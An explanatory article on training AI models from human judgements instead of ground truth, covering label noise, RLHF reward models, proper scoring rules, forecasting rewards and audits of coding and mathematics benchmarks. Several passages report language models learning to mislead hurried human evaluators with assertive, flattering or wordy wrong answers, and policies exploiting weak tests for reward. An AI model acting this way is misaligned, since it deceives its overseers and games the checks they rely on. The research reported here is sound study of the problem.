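# Learning accurate answers from human judgements instead of ground truth

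## Truth, verdicts and what a learner is trained on

Learning from human judgements means training a machine-learning system on people's opinions about what is correct instead of on the correct answers. Developers do this because correct answers are often slow or expensive to get. A biopsy settles whether a spot on an X-ray is a tumour, but a hospital cannot order one for every image in its archive. It can instead pay radiologists to judge the images. A system trained on their judgements may become more accurate than the radiologists, but it may also repeat their mistakes or learn to produce answers they like, even if they are wrong. The outcome depends largely on the kinds of mistakes the radiologists make.

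Every question in this setting has a *true answer*, which doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. A *verdict* is a person's judgement that an answer is right or wrong, or that one answer is better than another. The *output* is the answer given by the model being trained. In the X-ray case, the true answer is whether there is a tumour, the verdict is the radiologist's "tumour" or "no tumour", and the output is the model's choice between the same two labels. The output and the verdict can match and both be wrong. The output can also be right when the verdict is wrong, which is the desired result.

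The research literature on "label noise", meaning errors in training labels, starts from the same separation. *Deep Learning Classification With Noisy Labels* (2020), a survey, assigns each item a true label that nobody observes and a recorded label that may differ from it, and sets the goal of learning to produce the true one from the recorded ones. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the two ways of scoring a model different names:

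- risk = P( h(x) ≠ c(x) )
- disagreement rate = P( h(x) ≠ ỹ )

Here h(x) is the model's output on question x, c(x) is the true answer and ỹ is the recorded label, which in this setting is a verdict. A model that copies every verdict has a disagreement rate of zero, and its risk equals the raters' error rate. The user cares about the risk, but training on verdicts can only reduce the disagreement rate, because the training program has nothing else to compare the output with.

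### From web text to a reward model

Human opinion influences a modern language model, a program that generates text, in several stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word of a huge collection of documents, most of which people wrote and put on the web. Nobody judges anything at this stage, but the model still learns what people tend to write, true or not. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) give examples in *Truthful AI* from GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, which answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck and that people use 10% of their brains. They offer what they call a speculative argument that GPT-3 makes such mistakes because it is good at its training objective, so a larger model trained the same way would keep making them.

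In *supervised training*, which comes next, people supply an answer for each input, and the program adjusts the model until its outputs resemble those answers. For an image classifier, each answer is a one-word label, and for a chatbot it is a whole written reply, which developers call a demonstration.

Then comes *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe a version that shows all the parts. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for supervised training and then ranked several outputs of the model for each prompt. From the rankings the researchers trained a *reward model*, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Its training makes the gap between two numbers match the odds that a person prefers one answer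 to the other:

P(a labeler prefers answer A to answer B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) )

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In the last step the language model, now called the *policy*, writes answers to some 31,000 prompts with no human labels attached. The reward model scores each answer and an algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well. A penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from its supervised starting point.

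No person reads the policy's answers as they are produced, so the policy learns from a reward model's predictions of human verdicts. These predictions are only roughly accurate. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the judgements of some of their labelers and tested them on the rest, the models predicted the preferred answer 69.6% of the time for the new labelers and 72.4% for those they were trained on. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the method, calls the reward model an imperfect proxy for human feedback, especially on inputs unlike those in its training data.

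Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, use separate symbols for correctness (R*), the rating a person gives under time pressure (R^human), and the automatic score the policy is trained to maximize (R^train). R^train has the weaknesses of R^human and adds its own.

### What a verdict looks like

A rater can give a verdict by choosing a label from a list, approving or rejecting an answer that someone else produced, or comparing answers. Wen and colleagues asked the evaluators they hired to rate their confidence that an answer was correct, in steps from 0% to 100%, and counted anything above 50% as approval. Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons by having labelers rank four to nine outputs at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

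The form of a human judgement limits what a model can learn from it. A label or an approval is at least a claim about the answer, while a comparison only ranks two answers, so when both are wrong, the better one is still preferred.

Labelers' verdicts also depend on their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. The training verdicts in that study were therefore not strictly verdicts on truth, and the researchers had to measure truthfulness separately.

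Raters also often disagree. The training labelers in that study agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier project in which people compared summaries, labelers matched the researchers' own choices about 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers matched each other on roughly 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% when they discussed the pairs. The paper attributes much of the noise to difficult, subjective comparisons. Some of these may have no true answer. When there is one, disagreement proves that at least one rater is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that raters are right, because they can make the same mistake.

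### Kinds of wrong verdict

A teacher marking homework can make two kinds of error. Ticking a wrong sum is a *false positive*, and crossing out a correct sum because the pupil used a method she doesn't recognise is a *false negative*. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts, and the *false-negative rate* is the share of right answers that a judge rejects. It is useful to keep the two rates separate because a teacher who ticks everything has a false-negative rate of zero and a false-positive rate of 100%, but will still look accurate if her pupils get most sums right.

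Suppose she is tired and accidentally records the wrong verdict on one sum in twenty, whatever the sum. This is *random error*, which means that once the true answer is fixed, the chance of a wrong verdict does not depend on the question or on how the answer reads. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) formalises this as a table of probabilities, T(i, j) = P(recorded label is j | true label is i), that do not depend on the item's content. The error rates may differ between true labels. A rater who rejects 30% of true claims and accepts 10% of false ones still makes random errors, provided no particular claim is harder than the others.

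Now suppose the teacher believes that people use only a tenth of their brains. She will mark that question wrongly for every pupil. A *systematic error* is a wrong verdict that recurs on particular questions or kinds of answer. Misconceptions are the most obvious source. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and finance, that some people would answer falsely because of a mistaken belief. Difficulty is another source. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) suggests that crowd workers' random slips are probably easy to fix, while errors on items that people find hard to classify seem harder to fix. Researchers long studied errors that depend on the item mainly by simulating them, for instance by flipping labels more often near the boundary between two classes. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) provided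 real examples, from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who relabelled two standard image collections.

Finally, a teacher who skims essays and gives high marks to long, confident ones without checking the facts will teach her pupils to write that way. An *exploitable error* is a systematic error in which the judge accepts wrong answers that have some feature the model can learn to produce. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or wordy, and a language model can easily produce answers like these. It need not intend to deceive. Evans and colleagues describe a system that tries out various texts and shifts towards whatever earned a reward, perhaps with little grasp of what makes a statement true. Not every systematic error is exploitable. The teacher who crosses out unfamiliar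 methods will drive pupils away from a good method, but she doesn't reward wrong answers.

### Scoring with a hidden answer key

When developers use verdicts because they lack the truth, the accuracy of the resulting model is hard to measure. Researchers therefore choose questions for which a better source of answers exists and keep that source out of the training signal. They treat its answers, called *gold labels*, as true when they score the model.

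In both tasks that Wen and colleagues used, the "truth" was also human work, done with more time and care than the verdicts under study. The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three to five people with no time limit had settled the correct choice for each question, while the study's evaluators had three minutes. In the question-answering runs, the reward came from models of human ratings, and the researchers used the answer key to measure how often the model was right and how often the hurried evaluators were fooled. For the programming problems, the key was a set of tests, 34 per problem on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all. Evaluators had ten minutes, and in a pilot they wrote 2.4 simple tests per program.

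*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses a more general design called *sandwiching*, taken from a proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Non-experts, who know less than the model in some respect, try to get reliable answers from it without help from experts or their written work. Experts take part only at the end, when they judge how well the non-experts did. An existing test set with known answers can replace the experts, as it did in this study. The design fails if the non-experts know too much, so Bowman and colleagues left out two of their ten participants, who had scored 84% and 89% without the model's help, against 57% and 49% for the others on the same tasks. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still uses these roles, and measures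 a method by the gap between what non-experts and experts achieve with it.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF paper, calls it "perilous" to evaluate a trained model by asking the raters who supplied its training judgements. High marks from these raters show that the model has fitted their judgements, but not that the judgements captured what mattered. Training also rewards the model for exploiting quirks of the labelling.

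Gold labels can also be flawed. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), AI judges had to flag any factual error in answers based on source passages, but the reference label recorded only whether an answer had adopted one particular planted falsehood. People reviewed 25 cases in which a judge had apparently raised a false alarm. In 22 the judge had found a different, real error, two were mistakes in the reference label, one was unclear, and none was a genuine false alarm. The sample is small, and the paper puts the upper bound on genuine false alarms among such cases at about 12%. Even so, scoring against the reference label would have penalised judges for finding real errors. Scores can also mislead when a model may decline to answer. *HalluLens* (2025), a later benchmark, notes that a model can avoid falsehoods on TruthfulQA by saying nothing useful.

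The larger limit is that hidden answer keys exist only for questions somebody can answer. Any conclusion about questions no expert can answer is therefore an inference from these experiments.

### Negligent falsehoods

Anyone who wants to hold a deployed system to account faces the same difficulty, since the true answer is not available on request. Evans and colleagues considered what rule an outside body could enforce. A ban on lying in the ordinary sense would be hard to apply, because a human lie is usually a falsehood that the speaker disbelieves, and it is unclear what, if anything, a given AI system believes. They therefore define an AI lie as a falsehood strongly selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no pressure towards truth. This definition does not depend on the system's beliefs, but an evaluator would still have to find out why the system made the statement.

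A rule of *honesty* requires a system to assert only what it believes, so checking compliance again depends on knowing the system's beliefs. A developer could escape the rule by building a system too opaque for anyone to identify its beliefs. Training that rewards both honesty and a convenient falsehood could also produce a system that believes the falsehood.

They propose a standard against *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Evaluators look at the statement and the information available at the time, and can ignore motive. They first decide whether the statement is too likely to be false, and then whether other contemporary systems in a similar position would have done better. Suppose a sales system claims that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light when they block only one band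 of it. If nearly all comparable systems would have made more accurate claims or admitted ignorance, the claim was negligent. The test ignores how capable the particular system was, because otherwise a company could excuse itself by deploying a weak one.

This is easier to assess than lying, but it uses a careful verdict in place of the truth. Evaluators who share a misconception will penalise a system for contradicting it. Evans and colleagues accept that any mechanism will make errors, and they suggest keeping judgements provisional and letting systems state unpopular views with suitable caveats. The comparison has a similar weakness, because if every comparable system repeats the same falsehood, none looks negligent. The evaluators may then have to build their own benchmark system. They must also understand a topic at least as well as the system they judge. In 2021 Evans and colleagues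 wrote that a group of experts outperforms AI on almost all questions, but they expected this to change if progress continued.

### A thousand claims

Suppose there are 1,000 claims, each either true or false, and a pool of raters who answer yes or no to each.

| Claims | Number | Chance that a verdict is wrong | Correct verdicts expected from one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 20%, independently for each rater | 720 |
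| Touching a common misconception | 100 | 90% | 10 |

The errors on the ordinary claims are random, because these claims are all equally hard and raters make mistakes independently of one another. On the other 100 claims the errors are systematic. Nine raters in ten get each of these claims wrong, and since there are only two possible answers, they all give the same wrong one. A single rater who judges the whole list can expect to get 730 right, or 73%.

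The training program receives the claims and the verdicts, but not which group each claim belongs to. The true answers stay in a hidden key until scoring. A model that only imitates one rater will also score about 730. The example leaves out persuasion, because a model that answers just yes or no cannot argue for its answer.

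## Accuracy measured against the world or against human judgement

The training program in the example of the 1,000 claims has only verdicts to learn from. Other tasks offer a more direct signal. Training can check a weather forecast against the next day's rain gauge reading, an election forecast against the count, and a model's code against tests. These are *world signals*, which come from an instrument, an event or a running program, while verdicts are *human signals*. Either kind can supply the *accuracy term*, the part of a training objective that rewards correct answers.

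*GPU Forecasters* (2026) gives a clear example of accuracy measured against the world. A language model reads a kernel, a small program for a graphics chip, and predicts which of eight ranges the kernel's speedup will fall into. The researchers check the prediction against the speed they measured on the chip, so its correctness doesn't depend on human judgement.

A training program treats both kinds of signal in the same way, because both reach it as recorded labels. But they pull a model towards different answers. Given enough data and a suitable scoring formula, the model's best report is:

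- with a world signal, P( the observation | what the model can see )
- with a human signal, P( the verdict | what the model can see )

When one of the 100 claims that touch a misconception is false, nine in ten raters will call it true, so a model that predicts verdicts perfectly gives "true" a probability of 90%. More verdicts from the same raters would only make the estimate of that 90% more precise.

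### A 70% chance of rain

A *scoring rule* grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. It is *strictly proper* if a forecaster gets the best average score only by reporting the true probability. The most common one in this literature is the *Brier score*, (p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%. The average score for reporting p is

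0.7 (1 − p)² + 0.3 p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21

The first term on the right is zero only when p is 0.70. The remaining 0.21, which is 0.7 × 0.3, comes from chance, so even a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average. A forecaster who always says 100% gets a perfect score on rainy days but averages 0.30.

If the people who label the days enter the wrong outcome one time in ten, whether the day was wet or dry, the share of days labelled "rain" becomes 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and the best report falls from 0.70 to 0.66. More data from the same labellers will not bring it back to 0.70, although a developer who knows the error rate can correct for it. The harm is small in this case, because a report of 0.66 averages 0.2116 against the real weather instead of 0.21. A labeller who enters "rain" for every overcast day would do more damage, because the best report for an overcast day would be 1.

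Many training programs use a simpler reward, one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. If the chance of rain is 70%, a model that says "rain" with probability p earns 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) on average, which is highest when it says "rain" every time. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) concludes that this reward should produce overconfident models. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) reports evidence that adding the Brier score to a right-or-wrong reward improves both accuracy and *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen.

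The Brier score alone can also work poorly as a reward when a model must produce an answer as well as a probability. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used a version that gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the model's confidence. They found that this reward alone discouraged the model from exploring answers to hard questions, probably because it can guarantee a reward of zero by stating zero confidence. Rewarding accuracy alone hurt calibration, so they combined the two rewards.

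### Training on forecast outcomes

A language model's training data ends at some date, so researchers can use later events as forecasting questions even though they already know what happened. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, using yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Their 14-billion-parameter model read news headlines from before a given date and stated a probability, and its reward was the negative of its Brier score. They trained it on 10,000 market questions and later added 100,000 program-generated ones. It saw the questions in date order, and only once each because a second pass let it memorise the outcomes.

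On 1,265 later questions, the combined forecast from seven runs scored 0.190, where lower is better. The same model had scored 0.215 before training, and o1, a probably much larger model from OpenAI, scored 0.202. The Polymarket price at the same moment scored 0.151, so the bettors' combined judgement was still much more accurate than the model trained on outcomes. AI systems can beat combined human forecasts, however. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* reports that a system from Mantic beat the community prediction in a leading forecasting competition in autumn 2025, without any extra training on outcomes.

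Turtel and colleagues also found that a proper score is not enough if the training algorithm distorts it. They first used a standard algorithm called GRPO, which draws several answers to the same question, subtracts the average reward from each and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose that a model's reports for the 70% event cluster around 0.70. If it rains, the reports earn similar scores, but if it stays dry the scores differ by more than twice as much. Dividing by the spread removes that difference and with it much of the penalty for being confidently wrong. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive the probability that the model ends up aiming for, which for large groups of answers is roughly

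target for outcome k ∝ (true probability of k) / (spread of rewards when k happens)

When reports are close to 0.70, the target for rain is about 0.84, and it rises further as the reports rise. Turtel and colleagues saw this effect when they compared standard GRPO, which put 39.3% of forecasts in the bottom or top tenth of the probability scale, with a version without the division, which put 7.9% there. Ye and colleagues ran a similar comparison and found that the division worsened the probability scores but made no significant difference to how often the outcome the model rated most likely was right, so counting only right answers would not have revealed the damage.

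Ye and colleagues also trained a larger model to search a news archive before forecasting. They used 1,028 events that happened after the model's release and asked for forecasts on several dates before each event ended. On 230 later events, the model's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5% and its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. This Brier score sums errors over all possible outcomes, so it isn't comparable with the 0.190 above. This model also did worse than the crowd.

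*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained three small models on events that had not yet happened. Each evening the models forecast about 500 events due the next day, and a program collected the results and updated the models. Over eight days their accuracy generally rose and their calibration error fell. The models could search the web, including betting sites, and Han and colleagues note that this may have given them a substantial advantage. If the crowd's forecast is the best evidence available, rewarding a model for predicting real outcomes can teach it to look up what people think.

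A developer can also train on the betting price itself, which is a human signal. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* reports that starting this way made training steadier, because prices are less random than outcomes, but the model also picked up the prices' limits and biases. Suppose the price of the 70% event is 0.65. A model trained on prices learns 0.65 quickly and stays there. Outcomes average 0.70 in the long run, but the average of n outcomes has a typical error of √(0.21/n), which drops to 0.05 only after 84 similar events. Until then, training on the biased price may well give a more accurate estimate. The paper reports much larger gains after a later switch to real outcomes, but the model's research tools had also been rebuilt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the signal.

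Single outcomes can mislead too. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 95% has a 70% chance of scoring better than one who correctly says 70%. The 95% forecast is worse only on average, with an expected Brier score of 0.2725 against 0.21 (lower is better). Xu et al. warn that a reward based on one outcome can encourage reasoning that merely rationalises that outcome.

### Four ways to lose accuracy

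A poor score can have four causes: chance in the world, faulty observation, faulty judgement and the learner's own error. Let q be the true chance of rain given the evidence, r the chance that the label says "rain", and p the model's report. Then

- average Brier score against the real weather = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²
- p − q = (p − r) + (r − q)

The term q(1 − q) is due to chance. The gap p − r is the model's own error, since r is the best report for the labels it learned from. The gap r − q comes from the labels, either because the instrument failed or because a person misjudged what happened. If the model reports 0.60 after training on the flipped labels, it is 0.06 below the best report for those labels, and the labels account for another 0.04. The two gaps can also cancel, so a model that fits its labels badly may report 0.70, the value of q, by luck.

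How much of an outcome counts as chance depends on the evidence. Suppose a satellite picture shows that the chance of rain is 90% on five days out of seven and 20% on the other two. The average chance is still 70%, but a forecaster who uses the picture scores 0.11 instead of 0.21. Ye and colleagues call the loss from missing evidence the *information gap* and the loss from misusing available evidence the *reporting gap*.

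To measure both, they took the articles that the model had found before and after training and gave them to several models that could not search. Each of these models scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with the articles found after training. With the same articles, the trained model scored 0.058 to 0.060 better than its untrained version. Most of the improvement therefore came from better use of evidence. Part of it was a better default guess, because the trained model was also 0.035 better without any articles.

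Each source of error needs a different check:

| Source | In the rain example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | A dry day after a sound 70% forecast | Collect many outcomes and see whether rain follows about 70% of such forecasts |
| Faulty observation | Leaves block the rain gauge | Compare with a second instrument |
| Faulty judgement | A labeller enters the wrong outcome | Repeat the labels, ask experts, or wait for a later outcome |
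| The learner's own error | The model reports 60% when 66% of its labels say "rain" | Test it on new labels from the same source |

Collecting several labels for each claim reveals slips but can miss mistakes that raters share. If two raters judge all 1,000 claims from the earlier example, they will agree on about 68% of the ordinary claims and 82% of those that touch a misconception, so they agree more often where they are less accurate. If experts re-judge only the disagreements, they will see about 306 claims. Even if they judge all of these correctly, about 117 other claims will stay mislabelled because both raters gave the same wrong label, and 81 of those will touch a misconception. Experts should therefore check some of the agreements as well.

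A later outcome, such as a biopsy result, can reveal a mistake that everyone shares. But when the judgement is a probability, one contrary outcome is only weak evidence that it was wrong, because unlikely events sometimes happen.

### Dividing the disagreement between people

Human labels have an internal structure that repeated judgements can expose. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a method from survey research and psychological testing to divide the variation into parts. For tasks with a single true answer, they write the tendency of annotator i to label item j correctly on occasion t as

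μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the true label and β_j is the item's difficulty. ρ_i is the annotator's lasting tendency, such as expertise or carelessness, and σ_ijt is a passing influence such as fatigue. Another formula converts the total into the probability of a correct label. For tasks where people may reasonably differ, the total also includes δ_ij, the annotator's own stable reading of the item.

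They tested the division on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators decided whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their choices. Two months later, the same four people judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

Chew and colleagues first treated the consensus as the truth. Errors then varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale), less between annotators (0.30), and least between occasions (0.22). The odds of error were about nine times as high for ambiguous items. Next, they counted a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it. The variation between items almost vanished (0.05), while the variation between annotators was large (1.19). They also analysed who accepted whose labels, and found that some pairs of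 people consistently accepted each other's reasoning more than other pairs did.

Chew and colleagues conclude that different readings explain the disagreement in this task better than noise around one true answer does. The evidence is suggestive, but four people are a small sample for estimating how people differ. They also note that two annotators may agree because they use the same shortcut. The method can show where annotators disagree, but establishing who is right requires an outside check.

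Sometimes even the consensus depends mostly on the counting rule. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski looked at GoEmotions, a dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments that people tagged with emotions. Five annotators gave five different answers for the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" The dataset kept any emotion that at least two of them had chosen, so the comment was labelled "approval", which three of the five had not picked. The dataset's creators trained a model on these labels, and it predicted them better than 87% of the annotators did. Kucharski argues that the model had at best learned the rule for combining tags, and could not recover what the writer of the comment felt.

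### Auditing the answer key

Human judgement also affects most signals that seem to come from the world. People place the sensors, which can break, and a model may learn to tamper with them. People also write the tests for programs and decide when a forecast question is settled.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, shows how a program's test result can be wrong. Each problem is a bug report from an open-source project, and a model's repair passes if it satisfies tests from the project's own repair. Three experts checked each of the 500 problems before the set appeared in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked the faults they reported.

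They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required the repair to be written in a particular way. For example, one set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentioned, so valid repairs without it failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

These are mostly false negatives, where the tests reject correct programs. The 59.4% applies only to problems that a model often failed, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. An audit of failures provides little evidence about false positives. OpenAI develops some of the models whose scores these tests lower, so it has an interest in finding the tests faulty.

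The tests can also overstate a model's ability. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. One required guessing a setting that the problem didn't mention, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the release notes that introduced that setting. A model may pass such a problem because it has memorised the project's own fix.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review in which humans made the final decision counted 200 broken tasks, while engineers working in parallel counted 249. The engineers most often chose weak tests, which let incomplete repairs pass, as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the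 AI-assisted review. Weak tests matter more in training, where an incomplete repair that passes earns a reward and the policy learns to produce more of them. The policy can therefore exploit errors in the tests even though no person judges the answers.

Even mathematics benchmarks can contain errors, although the true answer to a well-posed problem doesn't depend on a sensor or on anyone's taste. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a program checks each submitted answer. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a later human review, whose results were released on 12 June, found errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 135 of these and removed 12.

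Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's announcements, reports that correcting the errors raised models' scores and left their ranking broadly the same. This is consistent with the errors having mainly caused right answers to be marked wrong. The old answer key was therefore still fairly good for comparing models, but it understated their abilities.

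Forecast outcomes need human or automatic judgement too. Chandak and colleagues wanted more questions than betting sites offer, so they had one language model write questions and answers from about 248,000 news articles. A second model rejected 60% of the candidates, most often because the article did not clearly settle the question, and further filtering left about 52,000. During training, a third model judged whether each answer matched the recorded one, and manual checks found its grading correct in at least 95% of cases. Training on questions that contained hints of the answer made the model worse at forecasting, but training without the hints made an 8-billion-parameter model competitive with much larger ones. The signal was good enough to learn from, although each reward depended on a journalist's report and the judgements of three models.

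Missing outcomes are harder to notice than wrong ones. Han and colleagues had to discard an average of 35.65% of their questions because they could not retrieve a result on time. Some results were late, and some events had been postponed or cancelled. A model trained only on the remaining questions may underestimate how often planned events don't take place on schedule.

### Questions with no outcome to observe

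Many questions will never have an outcome to check an answer against. No later event will show whether a philosophical argument is sound, and historians may never find decisive evidence of a ruler's motives. A developer can train a model on questions that do have outcomes and hope that its accuracy carries over to the others.

The evidence for this is mixed. Chandak and colleagues found that training on forecasts also improved calibration on general tests of factual and scientific knowledge, though these all have answer keys. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, an exploratory study, measured how several kinds of training affected different parts of good reasoning. Training on the Brier score improved forecasts and made the model somewhat more willing to state unwelcome conclusions. But transfer was limited overall, and about half the combinations of training and test showed no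 benefit or a loss. The researchers also varied the models' instructions, and the instructions that led to more accurate forecasts did not tend to lead to more accurate reviews of academic papers.

For questions without outcomes, the researchers had to rely on an AI judge, whose scores had a correlation of 0.595 with human ratings. They say it is unclear whether that correlation would persist if a model were trained to score well with the judge. Developers who want accurate answers to such questions still need human verdicts, either to train the model or to check an automatic judge.

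## Random annotator error

A model trained on human verdicts can become more accurate than the people who gave them if their mistakes are random. The model learns patterns in the verdicts, and random mistakes follow no pattern, so it can learn what true claims have in common but can't learn to predict the mistakes.

Suppose each verdict on a true-or-false claim is wrong with probability e, whatever the claim, and a model is wrong on a share r of the claims. The model and the verdict disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The probability that only the verdict is wrong is (1 − r)e, and the probability that only the model is wrong is r(1 − e). Adding these gives

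disagreement rate = e + (1 − 2e) r

The first term, e, is the same for every model. When e is below one half, 1 − 2e is positive, so a model with fewer true errors also disagrees with fewer verdicts. The training program can therefore find the most accurate of several models without using any true answers.

In the example of the 1,000 claims, raters get 20% of the 900 ordinary claims wrong. With e = 0.2, the disagreement rate is 0.2 + 0.6r:

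| Model | Wrong answers out of 900 | Expected disagreements with one rater |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 180 |
| Wrong on 10% of claims | 90 | 234 |
| As error-prone as a rater | 180 | 288 |
| Guesses at random | 450 | 450 |

The perfect model disagrees with only the 180 wrong verdicts, while a model as error-prone as the rater disagrees with 288. Training therefore favours the perfect model, even though the rater judged only 720 claims correctly.

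The errors shrink the measured difference between models. A model with 90 fewer wrong answers than another has only 54 fewer disagreements with the annotators. If e were 0.45, it would have just nine fewer, and at 0.5 there would be no difference. Above 0.5, training favours the less accurate model.

### How many verdicts a learner needs

With only a few verdicts, a bad model can beat a good one by luck. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning from Noisy Examples*, worked out how many verdicts are enough to rule this out. Their learner has a list of N possible rules, one of which is always right, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest verdicts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule has a true error rate below ε if the number of verdicts is at least

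m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / ( ε² (1 − 2e)² )

A developer who doesn't know e exactly can use any upper limit on it that is below one half.

The factor 1/(1 − 2e)² comes from the shrinking gap in the table. A rule with a true error rate of ε disagrees with the verdicts only (1 − 2e)ε more often than the perfect rule does. The learner has to distinguish this gap from chance variation, which falls in proportion to 1/√m as the number of verdicts m grows. If the gap halves, the learner therefore needs four times as many verdicts. Compared with e = 0 in the same formula, an error rate of 20% multiplies the number of verdicts needed by 2.8, a rate of 40% by 25, and a rate of 45% by 100.

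Suppose there are 1,000 rules and the developer wants to be 95% sure of an error rate below 10%. The formula gives about 5,900 verdicts when e is 0.2 and 53,000 when e is 0.4. A list of a million rules would raise the first figure only to about 9,700, because the formula uses the logarithm of N. If every verdict were correct, about 100 would be enough, because the learner could discard a rule at its first disagreement. These are worst-case guarantees, and a learner often needs far fewer verdicts.

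The guarantee depends heavily on the errors being random. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li (1993) let an adversary replace some of the training examples, both questions and answers. They showed that no learner can guarantee an error rate below ε if the adversary controls a share of ε/(1 + ε) or more. For a target error rate of 10%, that limit is about 9% of the examples, whereas a learner with enough data can reach the same target when 40% of the answers have random errors.

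### Unequal error rates

Raters may accept false claims more readily than they reject true ones. Take a false-positive rate of 30% and a false-negative rate of 10%, and let q be the real probability that a claim is true, given what the model can see. The probability that a rater calls the claim true is then

0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.6q

A model trained to match the verdicts outputs "true" when this is above one half, which happens once q passes one third. The shift does no harm when the evidence is conclusive, because q is then close to 0 or 1. But if q is 0.4, the model outputs "true" and is wrong 60% of the time, whereas "false" would be wrong only 40% of the time.

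With a false-positive rate of 60%, the probability of a "true" verdict becomes 0.6 + 0.3q, which is always above one half. The model then calls every claim true, even though the verdicts still carry information. A developer who knows the error rates can fix this by raising the threshold, so that the model says "true" only when the predicted chance of a "true" verdict is above 0.75, or above 0.6 in the first example.

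Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, correct for the errors during training instead. Training works by reducing a *loss*, a number that measures how bad an output is. Let L_true be the loss of the model's output if the claim is true and L_false its loss if the claim is false. With FP and FN for the two error rates, the corrected loss is

- after a "true" verdict: [ (1 − FP) L_true − FN × L_false ] / (1 − FP − FN)
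- after a "false" verdict: [ (1 − FN) L_false − FP × L_true ] / (1 − FP − FN)

Suppose annotators mark 30% of false claims as true and 10% of true claims as false. A "true" verdict then gives a loss of 1.17 L_true − 0.17 L_false, and a "false" verdict gives 1.5 L_false − 0.5 L_true. If a claim is true, 90% of verdicts are "true" and 10% are "false". Averaged over these verdicts, the L_false terms cancel, leaving exactly L_true. The same works for false claims, so on average the model trains on the loss it would have had with the true answers.

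This correction works only if the errors are random and the developer knows both error rates. The developer can't work out the rates from the verdicts alone. If 60% of verdicts are "true", the raters may be perfect and 60% of the claims true, or the raters may have the error rates above and 50% of the claims true. Developers usually estimate the rates by getting gold labels for a sample of claims. If the sample includes 200 false claims, the estimate of a 30% false-positive rate has a typical error of about three percentage points.

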